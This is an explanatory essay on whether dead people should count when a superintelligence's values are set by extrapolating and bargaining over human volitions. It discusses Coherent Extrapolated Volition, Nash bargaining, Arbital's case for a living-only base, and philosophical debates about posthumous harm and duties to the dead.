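# Should the Dead Count When People Bargain Over a Superintelligence's Values?

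## What would people bargain over, and how do the dead come into it?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The goals that people give such a system could matter more than any law or constitution. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to take over scientific research and set off explosive progress in every technology. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he also worried that one system might gain a decisive lead over every rival. Its final goal would then decide what becomes of the Earth and everything within reach beyond it, and people might not be able to repeal that goal as they can a bad law.

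If we wrote down the values we think are good and installed them in a superintelligence, we might install our moral errors too. Bostrom points out that only about 150 years before his book was published, law and moral custom in the American South fully supported slavery, and that people today are very likely making some grave moral errors of their own. Several proposals would therefore have a superintelligence work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected more, and settle their disagreements by a vote or a bargain. Any such proposal has to specify who counts. Most people who ever lived are dead, and few authors have asked whether they should count.

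### What a person would want

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI alignment. It starts with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred asked without helping him get what he wanted. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. Extrapolated volition extends this idea beyond a single missing fact to what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected longer.

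Yudkowsky next imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Today's Fred might not recognise the man he would become. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance" and names two other problems. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not offered one. "Spread" is unpredictability, where the extrapolation leads to several different answers and the AI cannot tell which is right.

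Spread can come from chance or from facts that nobody has. Yudkowsky pictured the AI working from a complete readout of Fred's brain, or from an approximate model of his mind. No such readout is possible for someone whose brain decayed centuries ago, so an AI would have to work from whatever else survives. Spread should therefore usually be wider for the dead than for the living.

### From one person to humanity

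Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on. The AI would work out what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed in these ways together, arguing with and influencing one another.

Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, means strong agreement, without strong opposition, among many volitions that are clear and predictable on the point at issue. The strength of a preference matters as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing an outcome to require less agreement than steering the world into one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI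 alignment, gives the example that an AI should prevent a runaway machine from killing people, because nearly everyone would want that, but should not intervene over pizza toppings, because people would go on disagreeing about them.

These rules were tentative. In the same essay, Yudkowsky worried that requiring wide agreement would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting process that can then replace itself with whatever arrangement best fits people's volitions.

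### When volitions stay divided

An AI can leave people's disagreements about pizza alone, but this works less well when doing nothing also favors one side. If half of humanity wanted distant star systems settled and half wanted them left wild, an AI that did nothing would let whoever launched ships first decide. A majority vote would settle the question but ignore how much each side cares. In a bargain, people can give way on what matters little to them and gain on what matters a lot. The 2004 definition of CEV doesn't include bargaining, but bargaining is one way to fill a gap in it, and Arbital hints at this approach.

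Suppose two living people, Ana and Ben, must settle two questions about the far future. Ana wants the stars left wild and people free to copy their minds into computers. Ben wants the stars settled and the copying banned. Ana gives the stars a weight of 0.7 and copying a weight of 0.3, while Ben's weights are the reverse.

| Outcome | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana decides both questions | 1 | 0 |
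| Ben decides both questions | 0 | 1 |
| Ana decides on the stars, Ben on copying | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ben decides on the stars, Ana on copying | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The numbers in the first three rows come from an example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, by the philosophers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019). In their example, the two parties are moral theories, and one person is undecided between them. Ana, Ben, their quarrel and the variations on it below are fictional.

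What the pair should agree on depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party to a bargain gets if they reach no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In the weighted form that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use, it is the agreement $a$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

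$$(u_1(a)-d_1)^{w_1}\times(u_2(a)-d_2)^{w_2}\times\dots\times(u_n(a)-d_n)^{w_n}$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is the value of agreement $a$ to party $i$, $d_i$ is what that party gets without an agreement, and $w_i$ is the party's weight. Lotteries between outcomes also count as possible agreements.

Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights and both get 0 if talks fail. The product of their gains is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if each decides the question they care about most, 0.25 if they toss a coin for the right to decide everything, and 0 if one of them decides everything outright. The first option, a trade, has the highest product, so they choose it. The trade remains the solution until one of them holds more than 70% of the total weight. If Ana holds 75%, she gets a one-in-six chance of deciding both questions, and otherwise they trade. Her expected value is then 0.75, and Ben's is about 0.58.

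The disagreement point affects the outcome in a similar way. If the weights are equal again, but Ana would get 0.6 without a deal while Ben would still get nothing, she now gets 0.8 from the bargain and Ben gets about 0.47, because she has less to lose by walking out.

In a strike or a border dispute, the disagreement point is roughly a matter of fact. Extrapolated volitions inside a computer can't walk out of the negotiation, so somebody has to choose a disagreement point for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt faced the same problem with moral theories and listed several candidates. One gives each party the worst it could get from the available options. Another is the random-dictator baseline, in which one party, drawn by lot, decides everything. With equal chances, that baseline is worth 0.5 each to Ana and Ben, and the trade still wins. In other cases the choice of baseline can change the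 result, and it is one of the ways a designer's own values can slip in.

The formula does not require anyone to compare Ana's satisfaction with Ben's on a common scale, since multiplying all of Ana's numbers by ten would leave the agreement unchanged. Parties with identical values and identical fallbacks also pool their weights, so a thousand such people count exactly as much as one party with a thousand people's weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is not the best way to handle uncertainty between moral theories. Their conclusion does not carry over directly to people, who are the usual parties in bargaining theory.

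The moral parliament is a looser model of the same kind of trading. Bostrom (2009) proposed it in *Moral uncertainty*, with work by Toby Ord, for a person who cannot decide between moral theories. Each theory is given delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for support on different issues before voting. Someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to a theory on which everyone's happiness counts would live mostly for themselves, but might donate part of their income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the smaller delegation would use its influence on that issue. If the delegates represented people instead of theories, Ana's would vote with Ben's on copying in exchange for their votes on the stars.

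To stop a bare majority from taking everything, Bostrom had the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. He called the model a metaphor and did not think it exactly right. A later working paper, *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, favours a version with proportional chances voting, in which an option's share of the votes really is its chance of winning.

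### Who is at the table

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates and counts. Yudkowsky wrote of "those billions now in existence". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that "everybody" doesn't settle who is included, and lists doubtful cases: embryos and fetuses, brain-dead patients, people with severe dementia or in a permanent vegetative state, and the two hemispheres of a split-brain patient, which might each get a share. He also lists the dead, people not yet born, higher animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials.

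Bostrom's book suggests starting with the adults alive when the AI is created and letting their extrapolated volitions decide whether to widen the base. For the dead, this is delegation, since they start outside the base and the volitions of the living decide whether to include them. The book adds that the exact boundary may not matter much because there are relatively few doubtful cases. That may be true of fetuses and coma patients, but not of the dead, who outnumber the living many times over.

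Insiders may care about those outside the base, so outsiders would not necessarily be ignored. But Bostrom thought insiders' interests might be served better, and warned that under a rule of broad agreement, an ungenerous blocking vote could prevent the protection of outsiders such as animals or digital minds. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that designers cannot avoid choosing who counts by leaving the decision to the AI, because the first set of voters shapes every later decision about who joins them. Men, for example, voted on whether women should vote. If designers delegated the decision, the dead would likewise have no vote on their own inclusion, and unlike women, they could not campaign for it.

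### Claim, knowledge and weight

"Should the dead count?" includes several questions. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, note that alignment research often combines people's values implicitly or indirectly, which makes such questions easy to miss. Seth Baum separates them for any AI meant to follow society's views. Its designers must decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). For the dead, the questions are whether they have a claim, which decides whether they appear as parties in the Nash formula; whether anyone can know their wishes, which is needed to set $u_i$; and how much weight those wishes should get, which is $w_i$.

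A person can accept that the dead have a claim without accepting the rest. Suppose a potter who died four thousand years ago in a village without writing cared about what would come after her, and that this gives her a claim on later generations. Some of her pots survive, but nobody could learn from them whether she would want the stars settled once she understood what stars are. That doesn't weaken her claim, just as a debt doesn't lapse when the debtor loses the creditor's address, but it leaves an AI with no definite preference to enter into the bargaining on her behalf.

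Even if a full record of her wishes turned up, one could still hold that she should have no weight of her own in the bargain. Children are a familiar parallel. About a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen, as Baum points out. Elections routinely exclude children on the ground that they lack the judgement to vote, but few people infer that adults owe them nothing. Similarly, someone might want the living to keep their promises to the dead, yet give the dead no weight in the bargain. In the formula, a weight of zero turns a party's factor into 1, so the agreement is the same as it would be without that party.

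Conversely, a historian may know rather well what Cicero wanted for Rome from the hundreds of letters he left, yet deny that anyone now owes it to him.

Even someone who accepts the claim and trusts the evidence has to decide how much weight each person gets. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry lists several schemes: equal weight for each living person, weight according to present influence in the world, and equal weight for every human who has ever lived. The commenter thought none of them stood out as the one everybody would naturally settle on. The choice also affects what people have reason to do beforehand. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could try to change whose values an AI picks up by changing the population, through fertility policy or even genocide. When only the living have weight, killing people removes their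 wishes from the count. Equal weight for everyone who ever lived would take away that advantage. But like-minded parties pool their weights, so an outlook that was common for thousands of years and has since disappeared could enter the bargain as one of the parties with the most weight.

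## Why do the main proposals count only the living?

The 2004 essay on CEV contains no argument for leaving out the dead. Yudkowsky planned to start from humanity's billions "as they exist today" and let the majority's volition decide later whether to add anyone else. His example was chimpanzees. In the Q&A at the end of the essay, a reader asked whether the AI would take the volitions of "current and historical humans" as its data. Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of a detailed model of each individual mind, but he didn't say whether historical humans would be included.

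Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky does ask, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He is discussing whether programmers should look at what the AI is about to do and cancel it if it shocks them. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing America in 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had ended slavery without leaving the decision to white voters in each state, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. The example is a weak reason to exclude the dead, because these Americans react on sight, without the learning and reflection that extrapolation would add, and Yudkowsky expects people alive today to react just as badly to the distant future.

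Arbital addresses this question directly in a passage headed "Why not extrapolate deceased humans?" The passage first concedes two points in favor of including the dead. Some of them did contribute, such as I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote in 1965 about machines designing ever smarter machines. Dead humans are also less likely to want something alien to us than any of the other outsiders the entry considers, which include other mammals and intelligent life elsewhere.

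Three reasons for counting only the living remain. First, the living are a simple group to define. Second, if it would be nice or fair to include someone like Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and died in 1964, a supermajority of living people's extrapolated volitions can decide to include him. Third, Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if they never do.

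A more recent proposal, *Moral Alignment*, takes up Ronen Bar's idea that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings. It raises the concern that an AI aligned only with people might ignore factory-farmed animals, shrimp and bugs, but it never mentions dead humans.

### A line that everyone can see

The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who can't talk to each other can often still coordinate by picking the option that stands out. Game theorists call this option a Schelling point, and in Arbital's account the living are the Schelling point for an extrapolation base. Suppose Alice asks Carol to help make the AI follow Alice's volition instead of Bob's. Carol has no reason to agree unless she thinks Alice's volition is closer to her own than Bob's is, and at that stage it would be simpler for all of them to count everyone.

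Yudkowsky had a practical reason for this. He wanted to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting rules, and a complicated base gives them more to fight over. If vegans insisted on including animals, ancestor-worshippers their forebears, and parents future generations, they might never reach agreement.

But "everyone who has ever lived" is about as short a rule as "everyone alive". The Arbital commenter who listed rival weighting schemes gave this rule to an invented character called "Dennis". It has no clear starting point in prehistory, because there was no first human. The living-only rule has an unclear boundary too. The Arbital entry says the people who should count include "retrievable cryonics patients", who arranged to have their bodies or brains frozen after death in the hope of revival. The law already regards them as dead, so the rule separates people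 who could be revived from people who couldn't. Nobody will know exactly who belongs in each group until a superintelligence can attempt the revivals.

The living are still far easier to list than the dead, and everyone who would have to sign an agreement is alive. Counting only the living is therefore a good prediction of what living people would agree to, but these reasons are weaker as a justification for it. Arbital's circle "includes everyone in the current political process", but when only men could vote, a circle drawn that way would have left out women.

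Yudkowsky's rule for judging advice about whom an AI should serve was to delete the adviser's own name before considering it. The advice to count only the living contains no names, but everyone who can give it belongs to the group it favours.

### Leaving it to the living

The case for delegation is that the people who are counted will correct a wrongful exclusion. Arbital makes this case at more length about mammals. If people ought to count mammals, they will come to that view once they have learned more and thought longer, whereas including mammals from the start could make a mistake permanent if they ought not to be counted. The same argument can be made equally well about the dead.

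The argument from delegation also works for much smaller groups. The project's staff could extrapolate only themselves and trust their wiser selves to include the other eight billion people if that was right. The entry raises this problem and answers that the rest of humanity, unlike other mammals, can let the project go ahead or get angry about it. Designers therefore need some reason besides delegation for choosing the first group, and the entry's reason is the power to object.

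The entry makes a stronger claim about mammals, that if our extrapolated volitions decline to include them, then including them wasn't right. This claim depends on a theory that "right" refers, for each speaker, to what that speaker's own brain would want after extrapolation. On that theory, a Roman who asked whether it was right for later generations to count her would be asking about her own extrapolated volition. Ours might agree with hers, but nothing in the theory makes the answer to her question depend on ours.

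Neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital works out when the living would vote to include the dead, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose there are $N$ living people, and counting the dead would move a share $s$ of the total say over the future from the living to the dead. A living voter gives weight 1 to her own say, weight $a$ to the say of other living people, and weight $c$ to the say of the dead. She prefers to include the dead when

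$$c\,s > \frac{s}{N} + a\,s\,\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The left side is the dead's gain as she values it, and the right side is the loss to herself and to the rest of the living. With billions of living people, her own loss is tiny, so the condition is approximately $c > a$. She votes to include the dead only if she cares more about their having a say than about living strangers having one. Someone who gives living strangers a weight of 0.5 and the dead a weight of 0.2 would vote no, even though she cares about both.

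Wishes do better when granting them takes little from the living. Suppose keeping a burial ground undisturbed matters three times as much to the dead as having the land matters to the living. The same voter now compares 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and votes yes. Delegation should therefore protect graves, and promises that are easy to keep, much more reliably than it would give the dead a general say over what happens to the stars.

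The model is crude. It treats influence as a fixed total to be divided, but where the dead and the living want the same things, counting the dead takes almost nothing from the living and changes almost nothing. It also treats $a$ and $c$ as fixed, though more knowledge and reflection could change both. People might come to care more about the dead, or conclude that the dead have nothing left to gain.

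The voting rule also matters. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* discusses AIs that act on what billions of extrapolated humans want. Some of these AIs follow the Condorcet criterion, which says that an option must win if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Under this rule, a bloc of 51% who agree about everything always wins. If that bloc preferred to ignore the dead, the other 49% couldn't get them included, however strongly they felt. Including the dead would be even harder under Arbital's supermajority requirement.

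In a bargain, the 49% could secure some protection for the dead by conceding something else. Arbital considers it fair that people who want animals protected should have to use some of their own influence to achieve it. Under the same rule, a woman who wants the AI to respect her ancestors' wishes would get less of what she wants elsewhere than a neighbour who never thinks about his.

Under delegation, the dead would get only what the living chose to give them, and the living would choose which of the dead to include. Szilard has admirers who could plead for him, but a people wiped out by a conqueror has no descendants to do so, and hardly anyone alive knows what its members wanted. The living would also find it easiest to honour wishes they already share, though the dead need the least help with those. And the living might later take back what they gave. Yudkowsky thought it "a real possibility"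 that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He was unwilling to forbid this in the starting rules, for fear of also forbidding something that made more sense than he realised. If the living could disenfranchise each other, they could certainly exclude the dead, whom they had included only by choice.

### Who can make trouble

The dead can't protest, withhold money or build a rival AI, so an agreement that ignores them is about as stable as one that includes them, unless too many living people take up their cause.

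But many living people can't do those things either. Arbital gives four reasons for including very young children, tribes who have never heard of AI, and retrievable cryonics patients in the base. Ignoring powerless living people seems more like being a jerk than ignoring powerless dead people does. The powerless living will be present in the future the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them. And counting them keeps the boundary simple.

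None of this gives an infant any power of her own. If the entry is right to count her, then being unable to protest isn't enough to disqualify anyone, and excluding the dead requires some other difference between them and her. Many people would take offence on behalf of a dead parent too, and the offence could be especially strong where families honour their ancestors, so offended relatives don't provide that difference. Many people share the intuition about being a jerk, but it comes close to assuming that the dead matter less, which is the point in dispute. The remaining difference is that infants will be present in the future and the dead will not.

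A designer could avoid the difficulty by basing inclusion on power. A commenter on *Moral Alignment* argues that humans are in the base because they are the ones who control what future AIs will care about: "It's a question of power, and associated need to coordinate, not caring." On this view, animals need no place of their own, because people who care about them will use part of their share to protect them.

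Readers debating CEV online have applied the same reasoning to the dead. They argue that the best AI for you would follow your values alone. On this view, you include other people's values because those people can put pressure on you, and only people who are present and know what is going on can do that. If you feel sympathy for the dead, your values already include it, and an AI that followed them would act on it.

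This view is consistent and gives a clear answer about the dead, but it gives up equal weight for the living. Infants and uncontacted tribes would count only as far as other people sympathized with them, and adults would get unequal weights because they differ enormously in how much trouble they can make. According to a reply to the comment on *Moral Alignment*, a base chosen this way would probably overrepresent heads of state and the employees of AI companies. The commenter who invented Dennis raised the same problem under the Arbital entry. If the purpose is to prevent conflict, it is natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect, and equal weights would take a great deal of influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

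The first commenter on *Moral Alignment* answered that counting all of humanity equally is the easiest rule to coordinate on, at least in current society. The critic thought a deal among a few powerful people was far more likely, and may well be right about that. But a designer who gives an infant in a remote tribe the same weight as a president isn't allocating influence by power, and so can't exclude Szilard because he has none. The designer could still say that the infant counts only because including her keeps the rule simple, but that would be an odd reason to count someone.

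### Dying the day before

Suppose the AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive at noon on a Thursday. Ines dies in a car crash on Wednesday night, and her brother Paulo dies in another crash on Friday. Ines doesn't count, but Paulo does, and the AI goes on acting on a settlement that includes his wishes after he is gone. The AI could have equally good evidence of what each of them wanted, since it might have finished reading both their brains on Tuesday. A living-only base thus gives weight to the wishes of dead people if they die after the extrapolation. Yudkowsky meant the starting process to be replaceable, so Paulo's share might not last for ever, but neither the 2004 essay nor the Arbital entry provides for deleting it when he dies.

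Any rule with a deadline produces cases like this. Someone who turns eighteen the day after an election can't vote in it, and few people conclude that babies should vote. Likewise, Ines's bad luck doesn't show that Szilard should count. But she loses more than the young voter, who can vote in the next election, because there may never be another bargain.

Her complaint is stronger if she helped to bring the settlement about. Arbital presents CEV as a plan that people can agree on now and others will carry out later, once the AI exists, and it suggests setting up commitments now to hold those others to the plan. About 60 million people die each year, so if the AI first runs ten years after the agreement, roughly 600 million people will die in between. The old and the sick know that they are likely to be among them. They can still protest now, and they could reasonably refuse to support a deal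 that drops them when they die.

Fixing the list on the day of the agreement would resolve their complaint. The cutoff would be about as simple, and nobody could gain influence by outliving opponents after that day. The list would include people who die after the agreement, but not those who died before it, such as Szilard.

Suppose instead that Ines had signed up for cryonics, and that a team froze her brain on Wednesday night well enough for a superintelligence to revive her. By Arbital's reasoning she would count, but a neighbour who died the same night and was buried would not, although neither could protest on Thursday. The most serious reason for treating them differently is that she may live in the future the AI shapes and he won't, though the AI might have to decide whether to revive her. But this reason assumes that the neighbour can no longer gain or lose by anything the AI does,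 even to his children or the causes he worked for, and philosophers disagree about that.

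## Can people have interests after they die?

The neighbour who died on Wednesday night, whom we can call Tomas, spent thirty years compiling a dictionary of his grandmother's language, which hardly anyone still speaks. He left the only manuscript to the town archive, whose director had promised him that she would publish it. If she throws it out a year after the funeral to make room on a shelf, Tomas will never know, but he may still have lost something. If he has, he had a posthumous interest in the dictionary, meaning an interest that events after a person's death can serve or set back.

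The puzzle arises only if people stop existing when they die. If Tomas were watching from heaven, the loss could upset him in the ordinary way, so Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, assumes there is no afterlife. Heathwood's impression is that most people, when asked, doubt that events after their death could harm or benefit them, but two of the three main theories of well-being allow for this.

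### What each theory of well-being implies

Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves. Tomas feels nothing after the crash kills him, so on this view the director can't harm him. Hedonists can still say that the crash harmed him if he would otherwise have enjoyed another ten years, because it deprived him of that enjoyment.

Desire theories hold that people do well when they get what they want. On the standard versions, a desire is satisfied when the world matches it, even if the person never finds out. Tomas wanted people to use his dictionary and nobody will, so on these versions the director made his life go worse. Without some restriction, such a theory gives people posthumous interests in everything they wanted to happen after their death, which could be a great deal.

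The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this went too far. He imagined meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, strongly wanting the stranger to be cured, and never seeing them again. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, it is hard to believe that the recovery has made Parfit's life better. He suggested counting only a person's desires about their own life. The dictionary would probably pass that test, because it is Tomas's own work. Mark Overvold's stricter version would exclude it, since he counted only desires for events that can't happen unless the person exists at the time. Overvold chose this restriction partly because he couldn't see how events after a person's death could affect that person's self-interest. As Heathwood points out, it is difficult to settle on a theory of well-being first and then work out what it implies about the dead, because people's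 views about the dead help decide which theory they accept.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. If achievement is on the list, someone who spends thirty years on a dictionary achieves more if people use it than if it ends up in the rubbish. Tomas also died believing that his dictionary would appear in print. If false beliefs are bad for people, this one was bad for him, and the director was responsible for it.

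### Harms that nobody feels

Suppose instead that the director threw the manuscript out a week before the crash and told nobody. Tomas was still alive, but he felt no worse. In a 1970 essay, Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back while staying polite to his face. The view that what you don't know can't hurt you implies that this man suffers no misfortune as long as he never feels the effects, which many people find hard to accept. Robert Nozick's experience machine tests the same view. It would float you in a tank and give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel. Many people think they would be better off actually writing one, even if the two lives felt exactly alike.

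Aristotle had already compared the dead with people who are alive but unaware of what is happening to them. Joel Feinberg revived the comparison in 1974, and David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019) also relies on it. In outline, the argument runs:

1. An event can be bad for someone without making any difference to their experience.
2. If that is possible, an event after someone's death can also be bad for them.
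3. So an event after someone's death can be bad for them.

Heathwood considers this the most important argument for posthumous harm. Its first premise denies the experience requirement, the principle that an event can be good or bad for people only if it affects their experience. The requirement has some appeal. Shelly Kagan asked how something could really benefit a person if it never "touches" her. James Stacey Taylor, who defends hedonism, accepts it. Ernest Partridge reversed the argument. He was confident that nothing can harm the dead, and concluded that events nobody feels don't harm the living either. His view is consistent, but it means denying that the betrayed man was harmed, and his case seems clearer than that of anyone dead.

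Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, supports the second premise with a remark by Jeff McMahan, who wrote that it is hard to believe it matters whether a person's life's work collapses shortly before he is killed or shortly afterwards. Cécile Fabre argues that the timing does matter. On her view, an event can harm people only if it affects their experience, but it can do so by making that experience false. If the dictionary had been destroyed first, Tomas would have spent his last week enjoying the thought of something that no longer existed. After the crash, he has no experience left to falsify. Bowen replies that false belief isn't the main thing wrong in such cases. Someone could have corrected Tomas's belief by telling him what had happened, but he would still have lost thirty years' work, which is surely what he would have minded most.

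People's reactions to whole lives are less consistent. Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, imagines King Priam of Troy dying content while the Greek fleet is still at sea. The destruction of his city and his children still seems bad for him. Scarre also imagines Vin Gough, a painter who craves recognition and dies poor and despairing, years before critics decide that he was a genius. His later fame seems to have done him no good. Scarre's explanation is that the first story draws attention to what Priam built and the second to how miserable Gough felt. A painter who had worked confidently for posterity would gain from later fame, and a king who cared only for his own comfort would lose nothing when Troy fell. Tomas worked for people who would come after him, so his case suits the defenders of posthumous harm better than many other lives would.

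### Nobody left to harm

The betrayed man at least exists while his friends are mocking him. The ancient philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it hasn't come while we exist and we no longer exist once it has come. The same reasoning applies to whatever happens later:

1. Something can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if the person exists at that time.
2. Tomas doesn't exist at any time after the crash.
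3. So nothing is bad in itself for Tomas at any time after the crash.

The first premise is the existence requirement, which says that a person must exist when the harm befalls them. The cause can come much earlier. For example, a company that dumps toxic waste may harm a child born nearby two years later. Someone can reject the experience requirement and still accept the existence requirement, and accepting it would block the step from the betrayed man to the dead. Partridge thought that a duty to the dead amounted to saying, "We owe X to P, and there is no P". *The interests of the dead* (2006) contrasts him with Feinberg, who saw nothing odd in the idea that some of a person's interests survive their death, as the debts and claims of an estate do.

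The argument leaves open whether the harm could occur at some other time or be done to something other than Tomas. Heathwood distinguishes four ways defenders of posthumous harm have tried to answer the argument.

Most of them, including Feinberg in his later work, George Pitcher and Steven Luper, say that the harm falls on Tomas while he is alive. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, explains how Pitcher reached this view in 1984. The philosopher Bishop Berkeley had a son, William, who died at fourteen. Suppose that William had a genetic condition that was always going to kill him young. Then Berkeley had the misfortune of having a son who would die young, whether or not he knew it, and even if he himself had died first. In the same way, Tomas spent thirty years on a dictionary that nobody was ever going to use. On Pitcher's view, this was bad for Tomas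 all along, and what the director did made it true.

Critics complain that this lets the present change the past. Heathwood answers with the example of Mia, a smoker who announces that today's cigarette is her last and then smokes another five years later. The later cigarette means that today's wasn't her last, but it doesn't cause anything to happen today. Taylor accepts such examples but asks defenders to show that harm can work the same way. Heathwood thinks they can, because whether a desire about the future is fulfilled depends on what happens later, and if an unfulfilled desire is bad for the person who has it, nothing else needs to happen to them. Joan Callahan objected that the director would then be to blame decades before she did anything. But the harm and the blame can occur at different times, and the director becomes blameworthy only when she throws the manuscript out.

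Philosophers also disagree about what harm is. Pitcher defines it as whatever goes against a person's important desires or interests, a definition that Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* dismisses as "false and useless". Walter Glannon requires a real change for the worse in someone's body or mind, which rules out posthumous harm. Fred Feldman suspected that the dispute was partly about the word "harm". He thought that events after a person's death might be bad for that person even if they can't harm them. Such events would matter nearly as much as harm in working out what the living owe the dead.

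Hauskeller has two further objections to Pitcher. If the director might have kept her promise, it wasn't yet true in Tomas's lifetime that nobody would use the dictionary, so nothing could have harmed him then. And if somebody found a copy 200 years later and the world eventually forgot it again, Tomas's life would turn from wasted to worthwhile and back. A defender can answer the second objection by saying that only people's estimates of the life's value change, not the value itself. That answer assumes that there are already truths about what will happen, which the first objection denies and philosophers have debated since Aristotle. Even without that dispute, placing the harm during Tomas's life awkwardly dates it to years when he was working happily and the manuscript was safe in his desk. Luper himself has noted that people don't usually think they have got what they wanted until it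 happens.

Feinberg had earlier looked for something that outlives the person and can be harmed. In the 1970s he proposed that interests themselves are the true subjects of harm, so the director would have harmed Tomas's interest in his dictionary. By 1984 he had given this up because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right". Daniel Sperling has since proposed a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé at one point suggested that people continue after death as abstract objects. But numbers are also abstract objects, and it is hard to see how anything could go badly for a number. Harming the surviving entity also harms Tomas only if it is Tomas, and then someone has to explain how a man became such an entity. Raymond Belliotti offers a less mysterious candidate, the person's life story, which can continue after death. But he concedes that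 spoiling Tomas's story isn't the same as harming Tomas.

Harriet Baber, and Frugé in later work, reject the existence requirement. On their view, the harm occurs on the day the manuscript goes out. Most people would expect that date, but it means that a misfortune occurs when no one exists to have it. Dating harms by the event also gives wrong results in other cases. Heathwood describes a new fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers who learns that they played in the 2018 World Series and wishes they had won. They lost, and on this view their defeat was bad for her in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

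One could also deny that the harm occurs at any particular time. On this view, Tomas is worse off because of what the director did, but there is no time at which he is worse off. Nagel said something similar about the harm of dying. But many bad things clearly do occur at particular times. A headache is bad while it lasts, and mocking a living man behind his back seems bad for him when it happens, though he feels nothing. A defender could reply that only harms after death are timeless, which Heathwood finds coherent but suspiciously convenient.

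Placing the harm during the person's life seems the least problematic of these answers, because it needs no new kind of entity and leaves the harm with someone who existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls it more promising than dating the harm to the later event. It works best for people who wanted something, because we can say when they had the desire. A theorist who thinks posthumous slander is bad even for a man who never cared about his reputation would struggle to say which part of his life it made worse. Anyone who accepts the experience requirement has no reason to adopt this answer. Heathwood concludes that it is difficult to know whether posthumous harm is real, which fairly describes the state of the dispute.

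### Wronging someone without harming them

Hauskeller thinks that the director wronged Tomas by breaking a promise, but didn't harm him. On this view, you can wrong people who no longer exist, just as you can remember them, but harming them, like kicking them, requires them to be there. You can also wrong living people without harming them. A thief who accidentally does you good by stealing from you still wrongs you.

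People generally find it easier to accept that we have reasons not to betray the dead than that the dead can be harmed. Some philosophers, including Feinberg, have tried to infer the second claim from the first, arguing that the best explanation for these reasons is that betrayal would harm the dead. But the broken promise already explains what is wrong with the director's conduct. In other cases, the explanation could be a property right or the person's stated wishes, and none of these explanations requires the dead to be harmed.

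Scarre warns that the problem of the missing subject remains, because someone who isn't there to be harmed isn't there to be wronged either. Taylor accepts this and says that there can be wrongdoing that refers to Tomas without wronging him. Scarre's own solution is that the director wrongs Tomas as he was when alive, just as Pitcher said about harm. Hauskeller's comparison with remembering helps somewhat, because even Taylor must allow that people can stand in some relations to someone who no longer exists. The director made her promise to Tomas, and that is still true now that he no longer exists.

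This middle view avoids the hardest questions about well-being, but it covers less. If Tomas had only hoped that someone would look after his manuscript, and nobody had promised to do so or owed him any other duty, there might be no wrong. Nobody now alive promised anything to the people of the distant past.

### Rights and past injustice

A duty can be about someone without being owed to them. If the director must keep the dictionary only because linguists need it, she owes this to the linguists, and Tomas has no complaint of his own if she doesn't. Similarly, if people should keep promises to the dead only because the living want their own wills respected, they owe this to the living. Bowen asks whether some duties are owed to the dead themselves, in which case the dead would have rights.

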